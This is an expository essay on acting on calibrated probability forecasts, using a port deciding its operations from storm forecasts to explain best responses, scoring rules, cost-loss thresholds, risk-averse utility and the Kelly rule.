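# Acting on calibrated forecasts: best responses and risk-averse choices

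## Forecasts, calibration, utility and risk

A probability forecast is calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster announces. For example, storms should occur on one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of a storm. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and machine-learning researchers now apply the same check to neural networks, including language models. What someone should do with a calibrated forecast also depends on how good or bad each result would be for them and on their attitude to the chance of a bad one. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty in philosophy and economics, provides methods for combining these considerations with the forecast.

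A port that receives a storm forecast every morning must decide, before the weather arrives, whether to run at full capacity, run a reduced service, or close for the day. The best choice depends partly on how far the port can trust the forecast and partly on how much harm a storm would do to the port.

### Calibration in a table and in a formula

A forecast is a probability or probability distribution that someone announces for an outcome before it is known. Here are ten days of forecasts.

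| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 20% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Storm | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes |

We check calibration by grouping the days by forecast. Five days had a 20% forecast, and one of them (day 7) had a storm. The other five had a 60% forecast, and three of them had a storm. In both groups the share of days with a storm equals the forecast, so this forecaster is calibrated on these ten days. The storm on day 7 does not count against the 20% forecast, because calibration is a property of a collection of forecasts and outcomes, and no single day can confirm or refute it.

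The formal definition says the same thing about a probability distribution instead of a finite record. Write X for whatever the forecaster observes, f(X) for the probability announced, and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 for a storm and Y = 0 for none. Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025), in *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, call a forecaster calibrated if, for every probability p that the forecaster ever announces,

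E[Y | f(X) = p] = p.

The left-hand side is a conditional expectation, the average of Y over the days when the forecast was p. Since Y is always 0 or 1, that average is the share of those days that were stormy. With more than two possible outcomes (calm, gale, hurricane), Y becomes a list with a 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 elsewhere, the forecast becomes a list of probabilities, and the equation stays the same.

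Real records never match forecasts exactly, so in practice people allow some error. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) requires only that the observed share lie within a small error ε of each announced value.

The US National Hurricane Center publishes such a check every year. Its forecasters give each area of disturbed weather a probability, in steps of 10%, of becoming a tropical cyclone within 48 hours and within seven days. They made 664 such forecasts for the Atlantic in the 2025 season. The 48-hour forecasts were generally well calibrated, with a slight low bias at 70–90%, meaning that cyclones formed somewhat more often than forecast. The seven-day forecasts were also too low at 10–30%. One season is limited evidence, because the outlooks come out every six hours and many of the 664 forecasts presumably concern the same few disturbances. But the record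 for 2023–25 looks similar, with good calibration at 48 hours and a low bias across most of the seven-day range.

### A calibrated forecast can be nearly useless

Suppose a rival forecaster had announced 40% on each of the ten days in the table. Four of those days had storms, so the rival is calibrated too, but the port learns nothing from the forecasts that it couldn't get from the long-run record. Guo and colleagues make the general point that a forecaster who always reports an event's unconditional frequency may be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone adapt their actions to each day.

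Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, put a number on the difference. They start from the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome (low is good), and split it into two parts:

Brier score = calibration score + refinement score.

The calibration score is the average squared difference between each announced probability and the share of days with that forecast on which the event occurred. The refinement score measures how mixed the outcomes are among days with the same forecast. It is calculated by grouping those days into bins and averaging the variance within the bins. A forecaster who sorts the days well gets bins that are nearly all storm or nearly all calm, and a refinement score near zero. In the ten-day table, both forecasters have a calibration score of 0. The one who announces 20% and 60% has a refinement score of 0.20, and the one who always announces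 40% has 0.24. The difference is small because the first forecaster's bins are still quite mixed.

In their own example, rain falls on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster announces 100% on odd days and 0% on even days, and has a Brier score of 0. Another announces 50% every day, which is just as calibrated over any even number of days, but scores 0.25. A third announces 75% on odd days and 25% on even days. These forecasts are not calibrated, but they separate rainy days from dry ones perfectly, and their Brier score is only 0.0625. Anyone who kept a record would soon learn that 75% means rain and 25% means no rain.

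That kind of repair works in general. Foster and Hart prove that replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days with the same forecast lowers the Brier score, in the long run, by the full calibration score, whatever the weather does. Poor sorting has no comparable repair, because sorting days better requires knowledge about the weather. As Foster and Hart recall, Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised procedure can produce calibrated forecasts against any sequence of outcomes without such knowledge, so a good calibration record is weak evidence of expertise.

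The same gap appears when the forecast is a whole distribution, say for tomorrow's wind speed. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated 10,000 days on which the state of the atmosphere, μ, varied from day to day and the outcome followed a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knew μ and announced that distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored μ and announced the same long-run distribution every day, with mean 0 and variance 2. A standard test checked whether outcomes fell below the forecast's 10% point a tenth of the time, below its 20% point a fifth of the time, and so on. Both forecasters passed, as did two others whose forecasts were distorted by design, which shows that this test is weaker than the condition in the formula above.

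"Probabilistic Forecasts, Calibration and Sharpness" recommends maximising sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distributions are, subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because anyone can make sharp forecasts by being overconfident.

### Utilities, policies and best responses

To choose an action based on a forecast, the port needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each pair of action and outcome. The number measures how good the result is for the port.

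| Action | No storm | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Full operation | +10 | −40 |
| Reduced operation | +6 | −8 |
| Closure | 0 | 0 |

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each forecast or observation, for example "close whenever the forecast is above 50%". The best response to a forecast is the action with the highest expected utility if the port takes the forecast as true. At a storm probability of 10% the sums are short:

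- full operation: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−40) = 5
- reduced operation: 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−8) = 4.6
- closure: 0

Full operation is the best response by a narrow margin. It is also the greedy choice, the action with the highest expected reward regardless of how widely its results vary. Reward is what the port collects, such as money, and utility is how much that reward is worth to the port. If every extra unit of reward is worth the same to the port, the same numbers can represent both reward and utility, and the greedy choice is the best response. The two choices can differ when a large loss reduces utility more than in proportion to its size.

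The best response changes at two storm probabilities. Going from full to reduced operation costs the port 4 on a calm day and saves it 32 on a stormy one, so reduced operation is better once the storm probability exceeds 4/36, about 11%. Closing is better than reduced operation above 6/14, about 43%. Weather services have long given users this sort of threshold. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson consider a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it guards against, and advise taking it whenever the forecast probability exceeds 0.1.

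We can use the payoffs to compare the two forecasters over the ten days in the table. A port that best-responds to the first forecaster runs a reduced service on the 20% days and closes on the 60% days. It earns 6 on four days, loses 8 on one, and ends with 16. A port that is told 40% every morning runs a reduced service throughout and ends with 4. With perfect foresight it would have made 60. Both forecasters were calibrated, and the port best-responded to each. When forecasts are calibrated, no other rule based on the forecast alone has a higher average utility than best-responding. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) take this result as the rationale for calibration in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*. But the guarantee only compares ways of using the same forecast, so a calibrated forecast can still be of little value if it is uninformative.

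It also does not cover what someone could learn from two forecasts together. In an example from Guo and colleagues, one expert announces a rain probability of 1/3 for the first two thirds of a period and 2/3 for the last third. Another announces 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. If both are calibrated, it must rain on 2/3 of the days in the first third, and likewise in the last. The middle third must then be dry, because otherwise it would rain on more than 1/3 of the days given that probability. If the rain is replaced by storms, a port that follows either expert alone averages about 0.9 a day, because it runs a reduced service through the middle third without knowing that it will be calm. A port that uses both forecasts averages about 3.3.

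### How much a bad outcome should weigh

A risk-neutral agent ranks actions only by their average result. When the forecast is 10%, it picks full operation and takes the loss of 40 on one such day in ten. A risk-averse agent will accept a lower average in return for results that are less spread out. Here, reduced operation lowers the port's average result by only 0.4 a day and cuts the worst case from −40 to −8. A port with large reserves may still choose full operation, but one that a single loss of 40 would bankrupt should probably choose reduced operation.

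The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) divides the standard theory into a utility function for results, a probability function for events, and a rule for combining the two, which is to take the average. A person can be cautious because of their utilities or because of the rule they use. In the entry's example, two people each choose one cup of coffee for certain over a coin-flip between no cups and two. One cannot tolerate more than one cup, so a second is worth little to them. The other would enjoy a second cup as much as the first but dislikes putting a guaranteed cup at risk.

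People who want a more cautious rule often use a risk measure, which summarizes the distribution of an action's utility in one number that also reflects the bad outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the α-quantile of utility, so utility falls below it with probability at most α. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average utility over the worst share α of outcomes, so it also reflects how bad those outcomes are.

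The port must therefore decide whether it can trust the probabilities and, if so, how much weight to give a bad outcome. These questions are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same action. Suppose storms follow 20% of the forecasts of 10%. Full operation then averages 0 on those days and reduced operation 3.2, so even a risk-neutral port should cut back. The problem in this case is the forecast, which should be corrected. The hurricane centre's seven-day outlooks are biased low in the 10–30% range, so a similar bias in the port's storm forecasts would affect decisions near its 11% threshold. Now suppose the 10% forecast is accurate. A port that still runs a reduced service is expressing a preference about losses, which no amount of forecast data can show to be mistaken.

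Doubling every forecast before acting on it can make a manager who fears a loss of 40 too cautious. The manager would choose reduced service on a 10% day, as intended, but would close the port on a 30% day, when reduced service would have averaged 1.8 and risked a loss of only 8.

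## Why trusting a calibrated forecast maximises average utility

If the forecasts are calibrated, a manager who doubles every forecast before acting on it cannot beat the best response on average, and neither can a manager who ignores the forecast and closes the port every day. Both follow policies that depend only on the forecast, and the proof for such policies takes only a few steps.

### The theorem and its proof

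Write u(a, y) for the utility of action a when the outcome is y, BR(p) for the best response to forecast p, and π for any other policy that assigns an action to each forecast. If the forecaster is calibrated, then

E[u(BR(f(X)), Y)] ≥ E[u(π(f(X)), Y)].

To prove this, take all the days with the same forecast p. The policy π assigns one action, call it a, to all of them. Because the forecaster is calibrated, a share p of these days are stormy, so the average utility on them is

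p × u(a, storm) + (1 − p) × u(a, no storm).

This is also the expected utility of a if the port takes the forecast as true. BR(p) is the action with the highest expected utility, so on these days the best response averages at least as much as π. The same argument works for every other forecast value, and the overall average is a weighted average over the groups of days, so the best response does at least as well overall. With more than two outcomes, the sum has more terms but the argument is the same. Choosing actions at random doesn't help, because a lottery over actions averages no more than the best action in it.

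The same step shows how much utility to expect. Within each group, the average utility that the port receives equals the expected utility it could have calculated in advance, so the two are also equal overall. In the ten-day table, reduced service on a 20% day has an expected utility of 3.2, and closure on a 60% day has an expected utility of 0. With five days of each, the predicted total is 16, which matches the total the port received, although no single day had a utility of 3.2.

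The proof assumes that the port's actions don't affect how often storms occur. This assumption is safe for weather but less safe for events such as a bank run, when the forecast is published. The proof also assumes that the port takes the same action on all days with the same forecast, so it doesn't cover a manager who also acts on other information.

### What miscalibration costs, and the cost-loss rule

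The port's best action changes at storm probabilities of exactly 1/9 and 3/7, or about 11% and 43%. Suppose that storms actually occur on 15% of the days with a 10% forecast. The port runs at full capacity on those days because 10% is below the first switching point, and it expects to earn 5 a day. It earns an average of 2.5, whereas reduced operation would have earned 3.9. The port therefore overestimates its earnings and also loses 1.4 a day by choosing the wrong action.

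These two harms don't always occur together. If storms occur 30% of the time when the forecast is 20%, reduced operation yields 1.8 instead of the expected 3.2, but it is still the best of the three actions. A forecast error affects the decision only when the forecast and the true frequency lie on different sides of a switching point, so weaker forms of calibration can be enough for a particular agent.

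The thresholds that weather services give their users come from the cost-loss model, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to Ångström in 1922. A user can pay C for protection against an event, or do nothing and lose L if it happens. Protection always costs C, and doing nothing costs pL on average, so the user should buy protection when p is greater than C/L. The port faces two of these problems, one at each switching point, with C/L equal to 1/9 and 3/7.

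One set of calibrated forecasts can therefore serve users with very different costs and losses, without the forecaster knowing what those are. But according to CAWCR, the Australian centre for weather and climate research, the relative value of a forecasting system is highest for users whose cost-loss ratio equals the long-run frequency of the event. A user with a much lower ratio would protect on almost every day anyway. CAWCR also notes that users in practice choose their threshold by looking at how past forecasts performed, which lets them compensate for miscalibration. A port that found storms on a ninth of the days with a 7% forecast could start cutting back at 7%. But each user then needs a long record of their own, which they wouldn't need if the forecasts were calibrated.

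### Forecasts that are calibrated against any weather

The theorem doesn't require a forecaster with a correct model of the weather, because randomised forecasts can be calibrated without one. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves this by treating forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the sequence of outcomes. Nature can always defeat a forecaster who doesn't randomise, for example by producing a storm exactly when the forecast is below 50%, so that every forecast is wrong by at least 50 percentage points. A forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run against any sequence, as long as Nature settles each day's outcome without seeing that day's random draw. Very little randomness is enough. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* gives an algorithm that only randomises between two nearly identical forecasts, p and p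 + ε, so in effect only the forecast's last digit is hidden from Nature.

*Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) sketches one such procedure. The forecaster chooses from a fixed grid of k possible forecasts. For each pair of forecasts, such as 10% and 15%, the forecaster tracks how much lower the total squared error would have been if every forecast of 10% had been 15% instead. This reduction is the regret for switching from 10% to 15%. Each day the forecaster picks a forecast at random, weighting each regret by the chance of announcing the forecast it would replace. The chances are set so that, for every grid value, the total weighted regret for switching away from it equals the total for switching to it. After T days no regret can exceed √(2kT), whatever the outcomes, so regret per day shrinks towards zero.

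Low regret rules out lasting miscalibration. If storms kept following 15% of the 10% forecasts, announcing 15% instead would have reduced the squared error by an average of 0.05² = 0.0025 per forecast. If the forecaster kept using 10% on a steady share of days, the total reduction would grow in proportion to T and eventually exceed the limit on regret.

A port that best-responds to calibrated forecasts does at least as well in the long run as it would under any fixed rule based on them. Such rules include "always run a reduced service", so the port can't do worse than its best constant action, even if the forecaster knows nothing about storms.

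The long-run benefits of trusting a calibrated forecast can take a very long time to appear. *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) compares calibrated forecasting with algorithms that an agent builds around its own utility function. Under the best calibration guarantee it cites for a single quantity, total error over T days can grow as T^(2/3), while an agent's own algorithm can hold its total regret to about √T. Halving the average error therefore takes eight times as many days with the calibrated forecaster, but only four times as many with the agent's algorithm. For forecasts of d quantities at once, the exponent rises to 2d/(2d + 1). With ten quantities, halving the average error takes 2^21 times as many days, or about two million. These guarantees hold even when an adversary picks the outcomes. Weather isn't picked that way, so forecasters with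 a decent model can do much better.

### Players who forecast each other

Opponents in a game react to what they have seen, so worst-case guarantees are more relevant there. Foster and Vohra studied two players who repeat a game many times, each best-responding to their own calibrated forecasts of the other's next action. They found that the players end up in a correlated equilibrium.

A correlated equilibrium is usually defined with an umpire, who draws a pair of actions from a joint distribution that both players know and tells each player only their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching from a recommended action, assuming that the other player obeys. A Nash equilibrium is the special case where the two actions are drawn independently. Foster and Vohra's players have no umpire, but the frequencies with which they play each pair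 of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria.

The proof groups rounds by the first player's action, as in the theorem about the port. The player may have chosen an action x after several different forecasts, but x was a best response to each of them, and calibration means that the opponent's average play in the rounds with each forecast matched that forecast. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so an action that is best against each of several forecasts is also best against their average. Therefore x was a best response to the opponent's average play over all the rounds in which the first player chose it, and the player could not have gained by replacing x with another action throughout those rounds.

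Lloyd Shapley's 1964 game shows that the kind of forecast matters. Each player has three actions, and in each round either one player wins 1 or nobody wins anything. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players mix their actions equally and average 1/3 each. A correlated equilibrium that divides play evenly among the six pairs of actions that produce a winner gives each player 1/2. If the players best-respond to each other's overall past frequencies, a method called fictitious play, they cycle through those six pairs in longer and longer runs and never get close to an even division. Some calibrated forecasting rules do lead to an even division, but calibration alone doesn't guarantee this outcome, since in almost every game each correlated equilibrium is the limit of some calibrated rule.

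Foster and Vohra also require players to break ties in a fixed way. In matching pennies, one player wins 1 from the other if their coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose both players forecast a 50% chance of heads in every round, so that heads and tails are equally good responses, and both play heads on even rounds and tails on odd ones. The forecasts are calibrated, but the coins always match, so one player loses every round despite an expected utility of 0. The theorem doesn't apply here because the tie-breaking rule depends on the round number, which isn't part of the forecast.

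### A scoring rule for every decision problem

Under the Brier score, announcing 10% when the true frequency is 15% is as bad as announcing 20% when it is 25%. For the port, only the first error matters, because it crosses a switching point. Foster and Hart (2025), in *Proper Calibeating*, connect scoring to decisions by deriving a separate score from each decision problem. The penalty for a forecast is the negative of the utility the agent gets by best-responding to it. For the port, this gives the following penalties.

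| Forecast | Port's action | Penalty if no storm | Penalty if storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/9 | Full operation | −10 | 40 |
| Between 1/9 and 3/7 | Reduced operation | −6 | 8 |
| Above 3/7 | Closure | 0 | 0 |

This penalty is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true distribution. If the true storm probability is q, no action has a higher expected utility than the best response to q, so no announcement has a lower expected penalty than q. Conversely, every proper scoring rule comes from some decision problem. One such problem is choosing which probability to announce when the utility is minus the penalty.

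The Brier score's split into calibration and refinement works for all these rules, provided we measure each penalty against a perfect forecaster's. Over the ten days in the table, the port with the 20% and 60% forecasts earned 44 less than it would have with perfect foresight. That gap of 4.4 a day is entirely refinement, because the forecaster was calibrated. If the forecaster sorted the days in the same way but announced 10% instead of 20%, the port would run at full capacity on those five days, earn 10 four times and lose 40 once, and make nothing over the ten days. The gap would grow to 6 a day, of which 4.4 would still be refinement and 1.6 would be the calibration score.

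That 1.6 a day is also the port's regret, the most it could have gained by remapping forecasts to actions, here by running a reduced service whenever the forecast was 10%. Foster and Hart prove that regret always equals the calibration score. The best remapping responds to the observed frequency in each group of days, which reduces the port's loss to the refinement score. The mapping the port actually used adds the calibration score to that loss.

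The port's score doesn't require a separate calibration check either. Foster and Hart show that the calibration score under any bounded proper scoring rule is at most a constant times the square root of the ordinary one. The square root appears because an agent's loss can grow in proportion to the forecast error, while the ordinary score grows with the square of the error. As the ordinary calibration score goes to zero, the regret of every agent with a bounded utility function therefore goes to zero simultaneously. Conversely, if forecasts are not calibrated, some agent loses by trusting them. For example, if storms follow 10% forecasts 15% of the time, anyone with a cost-loss ratio of 0.12 who trusts those forecasts protects too rarely. The result doesn't cover unbounded scores such as the logarithmic one, under which the penalty for a single confident mistake can be infinite.

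Refinement is different, because the ranking of two calibrated forecasters can depend on who uses them. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, one forecaster announces 20% on half of the days and 80% on the other half. A second announces 50% on six days in ten, 100% on two and 0% on two. The port averages 1.6 with the first and 2.0 with the second, because it gains a lot from the two days in ten that are certain to be calm. But a user whose protection costs half the possible loss does better with the first, with an average expense of 0.35 times the loss instead of 0.40, even though the second has the better Brier score.

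### What else the agent may know

In a November 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman objects that claims about calibration and good decisions often omit the theorem's condition that the decision-maker has only the forecast to go on. Once that condition is stated, she thinks the result can seem to "border on tautological". Yet people usually keep a human expert involved because they expect the expert to know something that the model doesn't. A doctor, for example, talks to the patient and may notice things that are hard to put into a dataset.

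Suppose the harbour master sees a heavy swell on one in five of the days with a 10% forecast, and that storms follow on half of those days and none of the others. The forecast is still calibrated, since 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. A port that relies on the forecast alone runs at full capacity and averages 5 a day, while one that closes only when there is a swell averages 8. In Foster and Hart's terms, the difference of 3 a day is the regret when one groups the days by swell as well as by forecast, and grouping days more finely never lowers regret.

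This changes the advice, though I don't think it undermines the theorem. The harbour master should best-respond to the storm frequency on days with that forecast and that swell, and a calibrated forecast doesn't provide that frequency. Hullman cites Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, who show that a decision-maker with extra information can't always find the best policy from calibrated predictions. An expert who overrides the forecast on a hunch may still do worse than one who follows it.

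A second calibrated forecaster provides more information, but usually only enough to narrow down how often an event occurs. Guo and colleagues' rain example, in which two calibrated forecasters together revealed a dry spell, was special because the forecasts determined the frequencies exactly. Suppose instead that two calibrated forecasters each announce a 10% chance of a storm on half of the days and 50% on the other half, with all four combinations equally common. When they disagree, the storm probability is at most 20%, which is lower than the 30% average of their forecasts. This is because the second forecaster announces 50% on half of the days when the first announces 10%. If storms hit more than 20% of those days of disagreement, they would hit more than 10% of the first forecaster's 10% days overall, and the first forecaster would not be calibrated. The same argument applies with the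 forecasters swapped.

Guo and colleagues propose choosing the policy with the highest worst-case average payoff across all frequencies consistent with every forecaster's calibration. A port that follows either forecaster alone averages 2.5. Closing when both announce 50% and running a reduced service otherwise guarantees an average of at least 3.1. Randomising between actions on some days raises that minimum to about 3.6. The best such policy can be found by solving a linear program. If the forecasters are exactly calibrated, it guarantees at least as much as following the best of them. Someone who knew how the forecasters got their information could often do better.

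### From averages to single cases

A calibrated forecaster can give almost everyone the wrong probability. Two forecasters may both be calibrated over the same group of patients and still give the same patient quite different probabilities. Hullman points out that this is awkward for doctors, who may have to defend a particular decision in court and can't do so by citing an average. More data of the usual kind doesn't solve the problem. Zhao and Ermon (2021) explain in *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* that estimating a probability from frequencies takes many identical cases, but each patient is different and has only one outcome.

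Zhao and Ermon propose letting the decision-maker bet against the forecaster. In their example, Alice is deciding whether to use a medical product. She gains $10 if it works and loses $2 if it doesn't. The forecaster gives it a 50% chance of working, so her expected gain from using it is $4. She offers a bet in which she pays the forecaster $6 if the product works and receives $6 if it fails. The bet is fair at the announced probability, so a forecaster who believes the forecast should accept it. With the bet, Alice ends up with $4 whether or not the product works.

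The same construction works for any action with two possible outcomes. The agent takes a stake equal to the difference in utility between the good and the bad outcome. If the forecast probability of the bad outcome is p, the agent receives the stake times (1 − p) after the bad outcome and pays the stake times p after the good one. For full operation at a 10% storm forecast, the stake is 50. The port receives 45 after a storm and pays 5 on a calm day, which leaves it with 5 either way. The port is sure to get the predicted utility of whichever action it picks, so it should pick the best response even if the forecast is wrong.

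The forecaster now bears the loss from any miscalibration. If the true storm frequency on 10% days is 15%, the forecaster loses an average of 2.5 a day on these bets, the same amount by which the port's earnings would otherwise have fallen short of what it expected. A forecaster with many clients can hope that such errors cancel out, but some clients may know more than the forecaster. If Alice already knows that the product doesn't work, she can take the bet just to collect $6.

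To limit this, Zhao and Ermon let the forecaster announce a range around each probability and charge for the bet in proportion to the width of the range. An algorithm adjusts the range according to past gains and losses. They prove that the forecaster's average loss then goes to zero, however the clients choose their bets and whatever the outcomes. The drawback for the client is that a wider range makes the guaranteed utility less precise. The scheme also requires that a payment can make up for the loss, which is plausible for a port's revenue but much less so for a patient's health.

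Zhao and Ermon tested the idea in a simulation using 2015 flight records from one large US airline. A neural network predicted whether each flight would arrive more than 20 minutes late, and simulated passengers decided whether to fly. Some passengers were cautious, judging each option by its worst case, and many of them avoided flights that would have been good for them on average. When the airline insured passengers by offering bets on delays, more of the cautious ones flew, and both the airline's revenue and the total utility of airline and passengers rose. The size of the benefit depends on how many passengers are cautious, which Zhao and Ermon assumed. In separate tests on other datasets, the expected loss calculated from the forecasts was almost always wrong for individual decision-makers, even after the forecaster had been calibrated.

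## Risk aversion as a curved utility function, and how much to stake

The cautious passengers in Zhao and Ermon's simulation judged each option by its worst case, so the exact probability of a delay didn't affect their choices. A less cautious agent can still be risk-averse while using the whole forecast. It applies a concave function to each reward, one that rises more and more slowly as the reward grows, and then best-responds as before. A loss therefore takes away more utility than a gain of the same size adds.

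### The port with a curved utility function

Suppose the port's utility is −exp(−0.05 × reward). All the values are negative, but only their order matters. At a storm probability of 10%, they are as follows.

| Action | Utility, no storm | Utility, storm | Expected utility | Equivalent sure reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operation | −0.607 | −7.389 | −1.285 | −5.0 |
| Reduced operation | −0.741 | −1.492 | −0.816 | 4.1 |
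| Closure | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Reduced operation is now the best response, and full operation ranks last. The final column gives the certain reward that would have the same utility. Full operation still averages a reward of 5, but the port values it the same as a certain loss of 5.

The theorem about calibrated forecasts still holds as long as the forecaster gives a calibrated probability for each outcome, because the proof works for any numbers in the utility table.

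The port's switching points fall from 11% and 43% to about 2% and 35%. Doubling every forecast would move them to about 6% and 21%. The curved function makes the port much more careful about the loss of 40 but only slightly more careful about the loss of 8. On a day with a 30% forecast, the port therefore still runs a reduced service, while the manager who doubles the forecast closes.

Over the ten days in the first table, the cautious port takes the same actions as before and still earns 16, because neither of the forecasts, 20% and 60%, lies between an old switching point and a new one. If the forecast were 40% every day, the port would now close every day and earn 0 instead of 4.

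A coefficient of 0.05 represents strong risk aversion. Any coefficient above about 0.0037 makes the port cut back when the forecast is 10%, because the expected reward from full operation was only 0.4 higher. With the exponential function, the port's choice also doesn't depend on its reserves. If the port instead maximises the expected logarithm of its reserves plus the day's reward, it runs at full capacity on a 10% day when its reserves are above about 283, and cuts back when they are lower.

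### When the forecaster announces only an average

Storms vary in severity, so let y be the severity on a scale from 0 (calm) to 1 (a full storm). Suppose full operation earns 10 − 50y and reduced operation earns 6 − 14y, which match the port's original payoffs at y = 0 and y = 1. The forecaster now announces the mean of y, and is calibrated if severity averages 0.1 over the days with a forecast of 0.1, and likewise for every other forecast value.

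A risk-neutral port needs only the mean forecast, because the average of 10 − 50y depends only on the average of y. A port with the exponential utility function needs more information. Suppose that in summer every day with a forecast of 0.1 brings a light blow of exactly 0.1, while in winter nine such days in ten are calm and the tenth has a full storm. The forecasts are calibrated in both seasons. In summer full operation is better, with a utility of −0.779 against −0.795. In winter reduced operation is far better, as the table above shows. A policy based on the mean alone can't be right in both seasons, because it treats these days the same way.

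Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, describe this as a general limit. Best-responding to a calibrated mean is optimal when the agent's loss is linear in the outcome, but risk-averse agents, such as investors who penalise extreme losses more heavily, usually have nonlinear losses.

The forecaster could fix this for one port by announcing averages of different functions of y. The port's utility is −0.607 × exp(2.5y) from full operation and −0.741 × exp(0.7y) from reduced operation. If the forecaster announces calibrated averages of exp(2.5y) and exp(0.7y), the port's utility is linear in these averages, and the theorem applies again. The average of exp(2.5y) is 1.28 on the summer days and 2.12 on the winter days, so the port can now distinguish summer from winter days. But a second port with different payoffs or a different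 degree of caution would need its own pair of functions.

### Serving many curves at once

Lu, Roth and Shi (2025), in *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses*, look for one list of functions, called a basis, that serves a whole class of agents. Each loss function in the class must be within a small error δ of some weighted sum of the basis functions. The forecaster announces an expected value for each basis function. Each agent then uses its own weights to turn these values into expected losses and best-responds.

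The most direct basis divides the range of outcomes into small cells, and the forecaster announces a probability for each cell. If a change in the outcome changes an agent's loss by at most L times as much (a Lipschitz loss), cells of width δ/L are small enough. For d quantities, such as wind speed, wave height and tide, this takes (L/δ)^d cells. With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, one quantity needs ten cells and ten quantities need ten billion. Risk-averse agents whose reward is linear in a single quantity have convex losses, which a smaller basis can approximate, with a size that grows only as δ^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors.

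The forecaster doesn't have to be fully calibrated. The algorithm keeps the forecasts right on average over the rounds in which an agent picks each action, a weaker condition known as decision calibration, and does the same for the rounds in which a rival policy would have picked each action. With n basis functions and T rounds, an agent's average regret is then at most of the order of

√(n/T) + 2δ,

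leaving out logarithms and factors for the number of actions and the size of the weights. A finer basis reduces δ but increases n. The best compromise gives the following rates, which hold even if an adversary picks the outcomes.

| Losses | Average regret after T rounds | Rounds needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | T^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| Convex, one quantity | T^(−3/8) | about 6 times |
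| Lipschitz, one quantity | T^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| Lipschitz, ten quantities | T^(−1/12) | about 4,100 times |

Risk aversion therefore adds fairly little to the waiting time with one quantity but a great deal with ten. The wait of 4,100 for ten quantities is still far below the two million implied by the guarantee for fully calibrated forecasts.

Lu and colleagues also bound the number of examples a forecaster needs when the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution and agents can choose from a continuous range of actions. For convex losses in one quantity, about ε^(−17/3) examples are enough to bring the regret down to ε. Earlier bounds for that case grew exponentially in 1/ε. For Lipschitz losses in d quantities, the bound is about ε^(−(4d+2)), so halving ε multiplies it by 64 with one quantity and by about four trillion with ten. These are upper limits, and some applications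 may need far fewer examples.

Knowing more about the shape of the losses helps. One family of losses consists of exponentials of a weighted sum, which includes the Cobb-Douglas function that economists use for production. The port's exponential utility has the same form, apart from a sign that doesn't affect the basis. For this family, regret falls as T^(−1/(ln d + 2)), so halving it with ten quantities (d = 10) takes about 20 times as many rounds. The constant in front, though, still grows almost exponentially with d.

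Tang and colleagues prove that when agents always take the best action, even checking whether forecasts are decision calibrated takes at least on the order of √m examples, where m is the number of basis functions. If agents instead choose at random, giving each action a probability proportional to exp(−β × predicted loss), the number of examples needed no longer depends on m, because a tiny change in the forecast can no longer flip an agent from one action to another. However, this rule makes agents sometimes take a worse action. With β = 10 and the utilities in the table above, on days with a 10% forecast the port would run a reduced service 86% of the time, close nearly 14% of the time, and run at full capacity just under 1% of the time.

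### The Kelly rule

So far the port has chosen from three actions. An investor or gambler must also decide how much to stake, and the standard method uses a logarithm as the concave utility function.

Take a contract that costs q and pays 1 if some event happens. A bettor with forecast p above q stakes a share f of their wealth. If the event happens, their wealth is multiplied by 1 − f + f/q, and if it doesn't, by 1 − f. The expected change in log wealth is

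p × ln(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative with respect to f to zero gives

f = (p − q)/(1 − q).

This is the Kelly rule. According to *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), the rule goes back to Bernoulli, and John Kelly rediscovered it at Bell Labs in the 1950s. At a price of 0.5 and a forecast of 0.6, the bettor stakes 20% of their wealth. When the forecast p is below the price q, the bettor applies the same rule to the opposite outcome.

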